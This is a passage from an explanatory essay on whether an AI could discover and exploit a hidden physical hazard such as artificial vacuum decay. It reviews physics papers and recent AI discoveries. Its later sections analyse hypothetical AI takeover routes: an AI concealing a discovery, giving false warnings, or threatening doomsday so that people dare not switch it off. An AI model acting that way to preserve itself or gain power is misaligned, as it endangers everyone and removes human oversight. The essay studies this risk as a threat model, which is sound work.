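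The cosmic-ray argument doesn't cover a machine that brings 1,000 particles together in the right way, because 1,000 cosmic rays have never met at one point with enough energy, although three may sometimes have done so. Strumia estimated that collisions between two cosmic rays may be up to 10⁶⁰ times more common than earlier safety reviews assumed, because the rays are crowded together where they form.

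### Two designs for a trigger

Strumia's original design would collide muons (heavy relatives of the electron) with antimuons to create Higgs particles that converge on a point. According to *Destroying the universe*, an accelerator for such muons would be about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Only a tiny fraction of the collisions would produce a Higgs particle, and the rest would fill the target with debris.

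The Higgs particles would also be in the wrong state. Each collision makes a particle in one place, moving in one direction, but the bubble needs every particle to be spread over a spherical shell that is shrinking toward its center. To produce such particles, the muons and antimuons would have to arrive spread over the shell and precisely matched to each other. djbinder considers preparing even one such pair "completely fantastical", and the bubble would need about 1,000 pairs at once. djbinder concludes that known interactions don't provide the right tools to create the bubble.

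In October 2026 Strumia published a revised version of the paper with a second design, which might not need this preparation. Four or more beams of electrons, all spinning in the same direction relative to their motion, would meet at a point. These electrons carry a type of charge that also acts on Higgs particles. If enough electrons gathered in one place, pairs of Higgs particles and antiparticles would appear from the vacuum. The electrons would repel the antiparticles and trap the particles, and each trapped particle would stimulate more to appear in the same state, as light does in a laser. The number of particles would have to grow only about 3,000-fold from the random fluctuations of empty space to produce the required strength.

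This design challenges djbinder's conclusion, because the coordinated state would form on its own. But Strumia's calculation leaves out the heat from the beams and the scattering of the particles in them, and heat makes the simpler schemes fail. Only a full calculation could show whether the design would work. Strumia did the new work with help from the AI models Claude and ChatGPT, so a physicist using current AI has already found a candidate trigger that was missing from the original paper.

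### Whether tiny black holes would help

Bubbles in a fizzy drink tend to form on scratches and specks of dirt, which reduce the energy needed to create a bubble's surface. Burda, Gregory and Moss (2015), in *Gravity and the stability of the Higgs vacuum*, argued that a small black hole could similarly help a bubble of lower-energy vacuum form. The black hole distorts the space around it, so the bubble can form at a smaller radius and with less energy. The probability of decay is roughly e⁻ᴮ, where *B* is usually between 1,000 and a million for the Higgs field. In some of their models, a black hole reduced *B* to 100 or less.

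In a later review, Gregory puts the mass of such a black hole at about a kilogram or less. For some black holes of around a gram, vacuum decay would be about 10 billion times faster than evaporation, so it would happen before the black hole finished evaporating. Any small black hole left over from the Big Bang would then have triggered vacuum decay as it evaporated, destroying everything. Since that hasn't happened, either the early universe made no such black holes or the argument is wrong.

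Critics have focused on heat. A small black hole is extremely hot, but the space around it is cold, and the original calculation in effect treated both as having the same temperature. *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (Geller and Telem, 2026) argues that bubbles emerge near the black hole with plenty of energy but lose most of it almost immediately by radiating waves. The energy a bubble can keep is proportional to the cube of the black hole's radius, so although smaller black holes are hotter and can produce more energetic bubbles, those bubbles keep less of their energy.

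A medium-sized black hole therefore increases the chance of decay the most. If the bubble's wall is a thousandth as thick as the critical radius, the formula in the paper reduces *B* to about a quarter of its value in empty space. This makes decay much more likely, but still exponentially rare. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) also finds only a weak effect, which disappears for the smallest black holes.

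In *False vacuum decay around black holes*, Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov (2026) made the most direct calculation by numerically solving the field equations around a black hole that radiates into cold, three-dimensional space. The largest reduction they found left *B* at 53 per cent of its empty-space value. If *B* were 1,000 in empty space, the probability would rise from about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to about 10⁻²²⁹. The radiation thins out as it spreads, so too little energy is left at the distance where a bubble has to form.

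Gazizov and colleagues conclude that black holes are probably not effective triggers of decay in the Higgs field either. They studied a simpler field instead, as did Geller and Telem, and both groups neglected the bubble's own gravity. Still, different methods now give the same answer, and the original argument that black holes could trigger decay depends on an assumption about temperature that no real black hole satisfies. djbinder gives an 80 per cent chance that the critics are right but does not cite Gazizov and colleagues, whose result would justify a higher figure.

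Somebody would also have to make the black hole. Gravity will collapse any energy packed tightly enough, whatever its quantum state, so the energy would not need to be arranged as carefully as in the Higgs bubble. But making a one-kilogram black hole would mean packing the energy of a 20-megaton bomb into a radius of about 10⁻²⁷ meters. Starting with the smallest possible black hole would require the galaxy-sized accelerator described earlier.

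### How djbinder reaches 25 per cent

djbinder combines these judgments into a probability that an arbitrarily advanced civilization could trigger the decay. If the Higgs vacuum is metastable, there is a 10 per cent chance that such a civilization could prepare the arranged Higgs state. There is also a 20 per cent chance that small black holes work as triggers and, if they do, a 30 per cent chance that the civilization could make them, or 6 per cent for the whole route. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

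1 − 0.90 × 0.94 ≈ 0.15

Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance of metastability gives about 10 per cent.

The Higgs field may not be the only source of instability. String theory, one candidate for a theory of quantum gravity, predicts an enormous number of possible vacuums, nearly all of them metastable. djbinder gives an 80 per cent chance that our vacuum is metastable in this way and, if so, a 20 per cent chance that an advanced civilization could trigger the decay. The product is 16 per cent. Combining it with the Higgs figure gives

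1 − 0.90 × 0.84 ≈ 0.24

which djbinder rounds to 25 per cent.

Most of the total therefore comes from a theory that nobody has developed, and djbinder presents the 20 per cent as a forced guess. djbinder gave the arranged Higgs state 10 per cent before Strumia's second design was available. If that design raised the estimate to 30 per cent, the total would be about 36 per cent. These figures do not apply to a civilization limited to the resources of the Earth or the solar system, which djbinder considers very unlikely to succeed.

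### What physicists said in a survey

For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. Twenty replied, 17 of whom had published on vacuum decay. Their average answer was 45.6 per cent, but the answers varied widely. Seven answered between 70 and 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Another seven answered 10 per cent or less, mostly because they expected the model to fail at the high energies involved. The other six chose 50 per cent, mostly to indicate that nobody could know.

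The second question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably induce the decay if the vacuum is metastable. Respondents came somewhat closer to a consensus on this question, with eleven saying there was no chance, but five gave 90 per cent or more. Stone and colleagues report a mean of 18.8 per cent, which is inconsistent with these counts. The five answers of at least 90 per cent would alone bring the average of 20 people to at least 22.5 per cent, and two other respondents answered 10 and 50 per cent, so the mean should be at least 25 per cent.

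The most common reason for answering zero was that the decay would have happened already if anything could cause it. The early universe was extremely hot, and every kind of collision has had almost 14 billion years to occur. But heat doesn't produce the coordinated state that Strumia describes, and natural collisions don't bring 1,000 suitable particles together. The observation selection effect also weakens this argument.

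Those who gave 90 per cent or more argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything the laws of physics allow. This is too strong, because those laws also allow the pieces of a broken glass to fly back together if every molecule exactly reverses its motion, and that doesn't mean any machine could arrange it. A Higgs bubble might be just as impossible to assemble, unless some process like Strumia's laser effect can do it.

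The survey received only 20 replies, so it is better evidence of disagreement than of what physicists in general believe. Some people who declined to take part feared the press would use the results to attack particle colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give lower answers. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about the survey, says that scientists in China could not open the online form. It also reports that respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own judgment highly gave a mean answer of 36.3 per cent to the second question.

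### What a modest lead would change

An AI modestly better than human physicists could probably settle some of these disputes. It is hard to calculate whether black holes trigger Higgs decay or whether Strumia's electron beams would overheat, but the equations are mostly known. But the mass of the top quark needs better measurements, which djbinder doesn't expect before the early 2030s.

Even with these answers, someone would still have to build the machine. By Strumia's formulas, each electron would need roughly 10 billion GeV. If the electrons gained energy at the rate djbinder assumes for the muon accelerator, each beam would need an accelerator about 100 million kilometers long, two-thirds of the distance to the Sun. Experimental plasma accelerators can add energy about a thousand times faster over short distances. Even if engineers could sustain that rate over the full length, each accelerator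 would be about 100,000 kilometers long, or roughly eight times the Earth's diameter.

Using particles with less energy would require many more of them, because the number of Higgs particles in the bubble is inversely proportional to the square of each particle's energy. At 10,000 GeV per particle, close to the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider, the bubble would need more than 10 trillion Higgs particles in one coordinated state, while the collider makes them one or two at a time.

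In principle, the accelerator could be much smaller. The strongest electric field that empty space can sustain would accelerate an electron to 10 billion GeV in about 8 meters. djbinder doubts that any realistic method could come close to such a field, but an AI that found such a method would remove most of the difficulty of building the accelerator.

An AI would still have to aim the beams. In Strumia's numerical example, the beams meet in a region about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ meters in radius, and the beam of a good electron microscope is more than 10¹⁴ times too wide. An AI could prove on paper that the design works and still be unable to trigger the decay until somebody learned to control matter on that scale.

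## Whether reasoning alone is enough to find a new physical effect

Reasoning alone can reveal more about some hidden hazards than others, so an AI with a modest lead could find some of them much more easily than others. An AI could check Strumia's electron beams by calculation, but somebody would still have to measure the mass of the top quark.

### Published facts, new measurements and new theories

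Some hazards can be found just by combining published facts and equations. Others depend on a quantity nobody has measured, or on laws of nature nobody has worked out.

| What the finder needs | Example | How much a modest lead helps |
|---|---|---|
| To combine published facts and equations | Ozone loss, nuclear winter | A lot |
| A new measurement | Castle Bravo's excess yield | A little, unless the AI has a laboratory |
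| A new theory | Vacuum decay through quantum gravity | Very little |

Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss mostly by combining published facts. Chemists had reported in the 1930s that chlorine exposed to light destroys ozone, and Lovelock's measurements showed that CFCs were collecting in the air. Molina and Rowland added a few laboratory measurements and worked out the rest on paper. Crutzen and Birks predicted nuclear winter in much the same way, using existing data on forest fires. The hole over Antarctica was harder to foresee because it depended on cloud chemistry that had been little studied.

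The designers of Castle Bravo needed better measurements, whether they were wrong about lithium-7 or, as Bates and Chadwick suspect, about how materials behave under extreme pressure. Finding a hazard that arises only from quantum gravity would require a theory that physicists have sought since the 1930s. An AI slightly better than the best physicists would probably not find that theory quickly, and would then have to show that it was right.

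A modest lead over humans helps most with connecting published facts, because the main obstacle there is the amount of reading. A physicist who reads one paper every working day for forty years gets through about 10,000. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, and this physicist will have read both papers in one pair in 10,000. An AI that had read them all could notice connections that nobody has had a chance to see, even if it understood each paper no better than a good physicist does.

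In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found such a connection by hand. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, and others reported that blood is unusually thick in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small clinical trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. Nielsen argues that putting together knowledge from the literature is much of what an outstanding scientist does.

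Established equations can also have consequences that nobody has noticed. In his 2023 notes on superintelligence, Nielsen expects many new phenomena to be latent in existing theories, as public-key cryptography was in older ideas about computation. But he adds that physicists have spent twenty years studying water from first principles and, as far as he knows, still can't derive the equations for its flow from quantum mechanics.

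Abbott Laboratories ran into an effect of this kind in 1998, when its HIV drug ritonavir, which had been on sale for two years, began to crystallize in a new form that was more stable and dissolved poorly. Traces of the new crystals seeded more, rather like the imaginary Ice-9, and Abbott had to withdraw its capsules. The second form had always been possible under quantum mechanics, but nobody in 1998 could have calculated this for such a large molecule. Chemists can now predict the likely crystal forms of many drugs.

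The discovery of fission required both published facts and a new measurement. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split some of the nuclei without realizing it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but almost nobody pursued the idea. An AI could have pursued it, but it could not have known whether a chain reaction was possible, because until 1939 nobody had measured how many spare neutrons each fission releases.

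### What AI has found that experts missed

Cryptography is a good test of whether an AI can find what reviewers have missed, because designers publish their schemes and invite others to attack them. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

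Earlier research had proved that HAWK could be attacked if somebody could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in its mathematical structure, but had left open whether anybody could. Claude reviewed the literature extensively, then found a symmetry it could use. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the security the designers intended.

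The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave practical advice. Two copies of Claude investigated the crucial idea; one rejected it too early, and the other made it work. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. The discovery therefore came from combining published facts.

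When Claude looked for weaknesses in AES, a very widely used cipher, it first wrote that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy to find, and later tried to switch to a different one. After a researcher told it several times to keep looking for something new, it found a way to make attacks on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. Unless somebody pushes it to look for a mistake, an AI that has learned physics from human textbooks might likewise assume that a safety review is right.

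In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic overturned a much more widely held belief, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that, according to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows roughly as

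*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

This grows more slowly than *n*, so no fixed *c* will do. OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied a proof in Lean.

Anthropic states in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The paper's 92 references include work on logic puzzles, multiplying large arrays of numbers, and the octonions (a system of eight-dimensional numbers), and few people would know all three subjects well.

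Computer scientists had used the hypothesis since 1999 to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments have now lost their support, but Fortnow and Gasarch point out that the conclusions may still be true. Similarly, the conclusion of a flawed safety review may still be true.

The new algorithm is also useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. An AI might similarly prove that a hazard exists in circumstances that nobody could create.

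These successes came from many attempts. Earlier in October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, but Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) note in *Open No More* that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it tried, which implies thousands of attempts. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but he still believes that P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field, needs new techniques that AI won't invent on its own. If he is right, hazards that depend on a new theory should remain hard to find for longer than the others. But in 2022 he thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of his proofs, and less than five years later AI was finding proofs itself.

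### Why a proof is easier to check than a claim about nature

A computer can check a proof line by line, and anyone can run an attack on HAWK to see whether it recovers the key. A high failure rate is therefore tolerable, because a program can discard an AI's thousands of wrong answers. Even in cryptography, checking can be slow when no such test exists. Claude found an attack on AES in about a week, but the attack needs too much computing power to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

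The lack of an easy test matters much more for rare effects. Suppose an AI considers a million possible runaway reactions, only one of which is real, and its reasoning leads it to accept the real one and reject 99 per cent of the others. It will still accept about 10,000 false ones, so any reaction on its list has only about a one-in-10,000 chance of being real. An AI working on mathematics could use the proof checker Lean to test a list of candidate proofs, but picking out the real reaction would take experiments.

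Nobody could safely test a planetary runaway by starting one, but physicists could measure its parts separately. For example, they could learn whether nitrogen burns by measuring its cross-section with a small accelerator, as Oak Ridge did in the 1950s. An AI could also rely on calculation where the theory is extremely accurate and all the relevant facts are known, which is why the AI-assisted recheck of LA-602 needed no new measurements.

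### What AI has found in physics

Several results from 2026 show how far AI can get in physics by calculation. Gluons carry the force that holds quarks together, and each one can spin in either of two directions relative to its motion. Physicists had usually assumed that if all but one of the gluons in a collision spun the same way, the simplest formula for the collision would give zero. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) reports an exception. Humans worked out the first few cases by hand, GPT-5.2 guessed the general formula, and another OpenAI model proved it.

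They confirmed the formula by checking that it agreed with established rules for how gluons behave. No detector could have confirmed it, because the exception appears only if momenta are complex numbers or the universe has a second dimension of time. Still, the result resembles the Castle Bravo story that Los Alamos told for decades, in which experts set a quantity to zero and didn't look at it again.

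AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* describes a more ambitious result by the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who used about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to work on quantum gravity. Calculations in this field often produce infinities, but his gave a finite answer. It also agrees with earlier theory in reproducing a known correction to black hole entropy, but no experiment has tested it. A wrong theory of quantum gravity could reproduce the same correction, so an AI would find it hard to be confident about a hazard that depended on such a theory.

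AI has also improved physicists' calculation methods. In *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations*, Wehlen (2026) reports that algorithms proposed by language models make calculations of particle scattering more efficient. Anyone can check such an algorithm by comparing its answers and running time with those of the old one. Faster calculations would help an AI explore the consequences of known theories, but they can't show whether those theories are complete.

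Experimental results are rarer. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, an international team has found AI remarkably useful for designing new experiments. In an earlier case, a program called PyTheus searched for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted, that is, to link their properties more closely than classical physics allows. The usual method starts with two entangled pairs and measures one photon from each pair together. PyTheus found a simpler arrangement that needs neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement. In 2024 physicists in Nanjing, China, reported that they had built it and that it worked.

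The arrangement surprised physicists even though it followed from the quantum mechanics they already knew. Physicists could miss a hazard in the same way. But they trusted the result because somebody built the device, and an AI without a laboratory would have had only the prediction.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

*AI in Science*, a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, suggests that ideas already arrive faster than scientists can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages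 of research, such as experiments and data collection.

The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and they worked in many fields besides physics. A growing backlog of untested ideas doesn't mean the ideas are good. But the survey is consistent with the difference between proofs and experiments. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46 per cent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

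Intelligence can reduce the need for experiments without removing it. In Nielsen's example, very clever physicists still needed an enormous accelerator to find the Higgs particle, though their cleverness probably made the detectors cheaper. He argues that even a perfect theory and unlimited computing power wouldn't tell us what human bodies are made of, because that depends on accidents of evolution. Theory alone wouldn't reveal hazards in the atmosphere or the oceans either, because they depend on what happens to be there. But physicists have already measured much of this, so an AI would not always have to start from nothing.

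Old data may contain effects that nobody recognized at the time, as Fermi's uranium experiments did. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where experiments are the slowest step, AI can compare earlier results with new hypotheses on a scale no individual could match. Such comparisons would help most with small discrepancies that each laboratory dismissed as its own error, but would not help with conditions that nobody has produced, such as those at the point where Strumia's beams would meet.

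An AI could also run a laboratory itself. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments and can be prohibitively expensive. An AI would therefore be able to find a chemical hazard, such as an unusually effective catalyst, sooner than one that required a large accelerator.

Even with a laboratory, an AI might look in the wrong place. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested whether AI models could discover the law of a simulated three-variable system by choosing what to measure. Scientists usually prefer the simplest model that fits the data, and make new measurements where the leading models disagree. Combining these habits can leave a blind spot where every model under consideration is wrong but they all agree, so nobody measures there. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 recovered the true law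 in all ten trials where it measured at least three points across the range it might have overlooked.

Sonnet 5.5 interpreted the surprising data well once it had them, but it had trouble deciding to collect them, as human experts did with ozone. The paper recommends spreading early measurements across wide gaps and then concentrating on anything odd. An AI looking for a hidden hazard could do the same with published theories by checking the cases that physicists have dismissed as uninteresting. But a real experiment has far more than three variables, so the AI could not check every gap.

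### Whether reviewers would find the effect at the same time

Human reviewers can use AI too. If the AI and the reviewers search the same possibilities at random, the chance that the AI finds a given effect first is

*a* / (*a* + *r*)

where *a* is the rate at which the AI searches and *r* is the rate at which the reviewers do. If both search equally fast, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If the reviewers search at a hundredth of its rate, its chance is about 99 per cent. A modest lead in ability therefore matters less than how much effort each side puts into the question.

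On October 16, Anthropic's model found an algorithm that disproved the exponential time hypothesis, and OpenAI announced a similar result ten days later. Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent. Other computer scientists posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement. If a physical effect became discoverable in the same way, an AI that found it and kept it secret might have only weeks before someone else found it too.

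But 3-SAT was already a famous problem, and both companies had reason to work on it. Few people would put the same effort into a reaction everyone considers harmless. Codreanu and colleagues also report that scientists who use AI have shifted toward safer questions. If reviewers also shift toward safer questions, they could have excellent models and still fail to examine neglected possibilities that an AI had a reason to look for.

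Reviewers may also have weaker models. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview when it found the attack on HAWK, and *some notes about anthropics new results* says its author has neither access to the model nor $100,000 to spend. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publishing it. If Anthropic had not disclosed the attack, or the model had not reported it, the designers would have had to find it with whatever tools they could get.

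A model of equal ability won't protect reviewers if it is the only one they use and it doesn't report what it finds. A second model from another developer would reduce this risk, provided the two didn't miss the same effects or withhold findings for the same reason.

The reviewers are in a stronger position when a hazard depends on a new measurement, because people run nearly all large physics experiments and usually see the data as soon as any AI does. An AI might interpret the data sooner, but the laboratory would still have them and could ask another model to analyze them.

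## Whether an AI could use such an effect, and whether to plan for it

An AI that discovered a hidden hazard could warn people about it or try to exploit it. One that missed it might set it off by accident. Only exploitation requires all four links in the chain, since a warning needs no equipment and an accident can happen even if no one has discovered the effect.

A warning helps only if people can tell whether to believe it. In the laboratory story, the AI could point to the step that fails, and physicists could check it. But if the danger followed from a new theory, they might need years of experiments to tell a real discovery from a mistake. The AI might also be lying, perhaps to stop a rival's experiment. After several false alarms, few laboratories would cancel an expensive experiment on the AI's word, even if the warning was right.

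### What exploiting the effect would take

The AI in the laboratory story could cause a disaster by keeping quiet. It would need no equipment, but it would gain nothing except the disaster. To bargain with people, it would have to decide whether and when the effect began, so it would need to control the laboratory's machine or build its own.

The cost of a "doomsday machine", a device that could destroy the world, largely determines who could build one. *Doomsday on the Cheap* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1965 passage by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who thought the end of the world would be almost inevitable if anyone could make such a device from $10 worth of materials. A price of hundreds of thousands of dollars would hardly help, because enough people would still want to play "games of power blackmail". At tens of millions of dollars, the outlook would be better but still very dark.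 Kahn believed a real machine would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, or about ten times that in 2013 prices. Only the largest nations could afford this. They would be unlikely to begin such a spectacular project before a crisis, and a crisis would be too short to finish it in.

An AI might be able to hide what it was building more easily than a government could hide work on a nuclear bomb. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants because they know what a bomb requires, but they wouldn't know what equipment to look for if the effect was unknown. The AI could present even a large machine as ordinary research. However, a large machine would need many engineers and probably a safety review, and the reviewers would examine the conditions the AI wanted to create.

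Kent considered a threat of this kind in a footnote to his 2000 paper on RHIC. A malicious group might obtain material contaminated with positively charged strangelets and threaten to use it to start a runaway, either in the Sun or in a fusion reaction on Earth. Kent wrote that a group able to do either could presumably "credibly threaten catastrophe by less exotic means".

The same applies to an AI that controls factories, spacecraft or large accelerators, since it could probably make more reliable weapons from known physics. A hidden hazard would help most if the AI had knowledge but few resources, and then only if those resources were enough to trigger the effect. Wellerstein similarly argues that when materials are cheap, knowledge is the main obstacle, which is why computer viruses are common and atomic bombs are not.

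### Why threatening to destroy everything is a poor way to rule

A runaway effect that consumed the planet would destroy the AI too, unless it had a copy on a distant spacecraft. Even that copy could not escape vacuum decay for long.

The prospect of dying doesn't deter everyone. In his 2025 essay, Nielsen describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders predicted an apocalypse that only their followers would survive, and then tried to bring it about. They bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium and, according to one historian, made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Their attacks killed dozens. A group like this might start a planetary runaway if an AI explained how, even if the AI had no goal of doing so.

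An AI that wanted to survive could only threaten to use the effect. The threat would work only if the people it threatened believed that the effect was real and that the AI was able and willing to trigger it.

An AI that threatened to use the effect would have trouble proving it was real, because it couldn't demonstrate a planetary runaway without destroying the planet. It could explain the physics, but experts who understood the explanation might find and disable the equipment, and other groups could make the same threat. If it kept the physics secret, nobody could distinguish its threat from a bluff. An AI can bluff without discovering anything, so a discovery it couldn't prove would add little to its power.

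People would also doubt that the AI would carry out a threat that would destroy it too. Kahn's doomsday machine avoids this problem by working automatically, so nobody has to decide to carry out the threat. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn concluded that such a machine would deter attacks very effectively but was still unacceptable, because a single failure would kill everyone. An AI could give control of the trigger to a simple program that it couldn't override, but then a faulty sensor or a misunderstood message might destroy the AI along with everyone else.

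Even a credible threat might not give the AI a decisive strategic advantage. For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, but their weapons were far better at preventing attacks than at forcing concessions. A doomsday threat would therefore be more likely to stop people from switching the AI off than to let it rule the world. That would still be dangerous, because an AI that nobody dared to switch off could gain power by other means.

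An effect that stopped by itself would be much more useful. The AI could demonstrate it in an empty desert and then threaten a city, without endangering itself. Bostrom's "easy nukes" would work this way. An effect that harmed living things but not machines would leave the AI's computers intact, although the AI would still need people to run power stations and make chips until robots could replace them. djbinder's inventory leaves little room for a new weapon based on physics, but it doesn't cover living organisms.

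### How an AI might trigger an effect by mistake

Suppose two theories agree with every observation of particle accelerators, black holes and exploding stars. In the simpler theory, nothing can trigger vacuum decay. The more complicated theory allows the decay, but only under artificial conditions that an AI's next experiment would create. If the AI always believed the simplest theory that fitted the data, it would see no danger and run the experiment.

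An AI that could build such an experiment would almost certainly have heard of vacuum decay, since physicists have written about it for decades. It would be more likely to overlook an effect that nobody had described. It could also avoid the mistake by giving each theory a probability instead of choosing one. A common approach is to halve a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival then has about a thousandth of the rival's weight. If the longer theory implied that the experiment would destroy the Earth, the AI would calculate a risk of about one in 1,000 and cancel the experiment.

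This method doesn't forbid every experiment. Anyone can invent a theory in which some new action destroys the world, but a theory with forty extra bits gets only about a trillionth of the weight. But nobody knows exactly how many bits a physical theory needs, and a small error in the count changes the estimated risk a great deal. The AI would also have to think of the dangerous theory.

Human physicists prefer simple theories too, so they could make the same mistake. AI might add to the danger mainly by increasing the number of experiments. Physicists took almost ninety years to get from liquid helium to a millionth of a kelvin, which gave them time to notice anything odd. An AI that ran its own laboratories might cover a similar range in months, especially if it was competing with another AI. But an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to check its plans, and could do so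 much more thoroughly than people do.

### What the four links multiply to

The probabilities in this table are illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate them. The three columns differ only in the probability that a suitable effect exists, which is the most disputed link.

| Link | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect exists and somebody could trigger it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
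| Reviewers have missed it | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10 |
| The AI finds it first | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| The AI can use it to its advantage | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **All four** | **1 in 2.2 million** | **1 in 22,000** | **1 in 220** |

The second probability is high because it assumes that the effect exists. If physicists had already found such an effect, we would probably have heard about it. Even if the AI were certain to find it first, the total would only double, whereas the disagreement about whether such an effect exists changes the total by a factor of 10,000.

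Someone who accepts djbinder's inventory would probably choose the low column, while someone who shares Nielsen's view of what nature might contain could choose the high one. But the probabilities aren't independent. Someone might raise the first by counting effects that require a machine larger than the Earth, as Strumia's design for triggering vacuum decay might. An AI would be much less likely to build such a machine, so the fourth probability would have to fall, perhaps by just as much.

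An accident requires only the first two links and someone to run an experiment that triggers the effect. If the chance of that experiment were 1 in 20, an accident would be as likely as exploitation, using the figures in the middle column.

### Whether the risk is worth planning for

The case against planning is that other dangers are far more likely and better understood. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated about a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, roughly 700 times the total in the middle column. Governments can also prepare for a pandemic by monitoring outbreaks and stockpiling vaccines, but they can't take such measures against an effect that nobody has described. Measures that keep AI systems honest and under human control would help against both a hidden hazard and more ordinary threats, so a separate plan might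 add little.

Governments usually allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear. Nielsen accepts that this approach has worked well for most technologies, but it depends on problems starting small. A runaway process with a sharp threshold might cause no small accidents first.

A few precautions are cheap enough to justify even if the risk is very small. An AI could act as the red team that Calogero and Kent proposed and recheck every existing safety review. If there are fifty reviews and each check costs $100,000, about what Anthropic's attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK cost, the total would be $5 million. If the checks removed 1 per cent of the risk in the middle column, they would prevent about 3,600 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, at roughly $1,400 each. In the low column, the cost would be about $140,000 per death prevented. American regulators commonly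 value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

This calculation shows that the checks could be worth their cost, but the same money might save more lives if a government spent it on preventing pandemics. The 1 per cent is also a guess, and with eight billion lives at stake even a tiny probability produces a large number of expected deaths.

The checks would also take experts' time. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that even a proof in Lean may need an expert to confirm that it states the theorem correctly. An AI that reported fifty possible flaws in a safety review might therefore keep a group of physicists busy for months.

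Laboratories also need rules for what to do if a check finds a real danger. The rules would have to settle whom the discoverer tells first, who can stop the experiment and how much anyone publishes. Biologists and AI companies have recently faced these questions.

### How biologists gave up on mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed, might escape both immune systems and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, give the example of a mirror cell whose descendants increase by only 10 per cent a day. With unlimited food, this runaway reaction, fuelled by nutrients, would produce around 10³⁰ cells after two years, comparable to the number of all bacteria now on Earth.

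Experts were slow to recognize the danger of mirror organisms. In 1992 the chemists James Brewster and Michael Laskowski warned that any that escaped would be immune to attack from normal life. But interest in making them grew, and in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave researchers $3 million to design and build mirror cells. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church initially said in a 2010 interview that mirror pathogens could not infect us.

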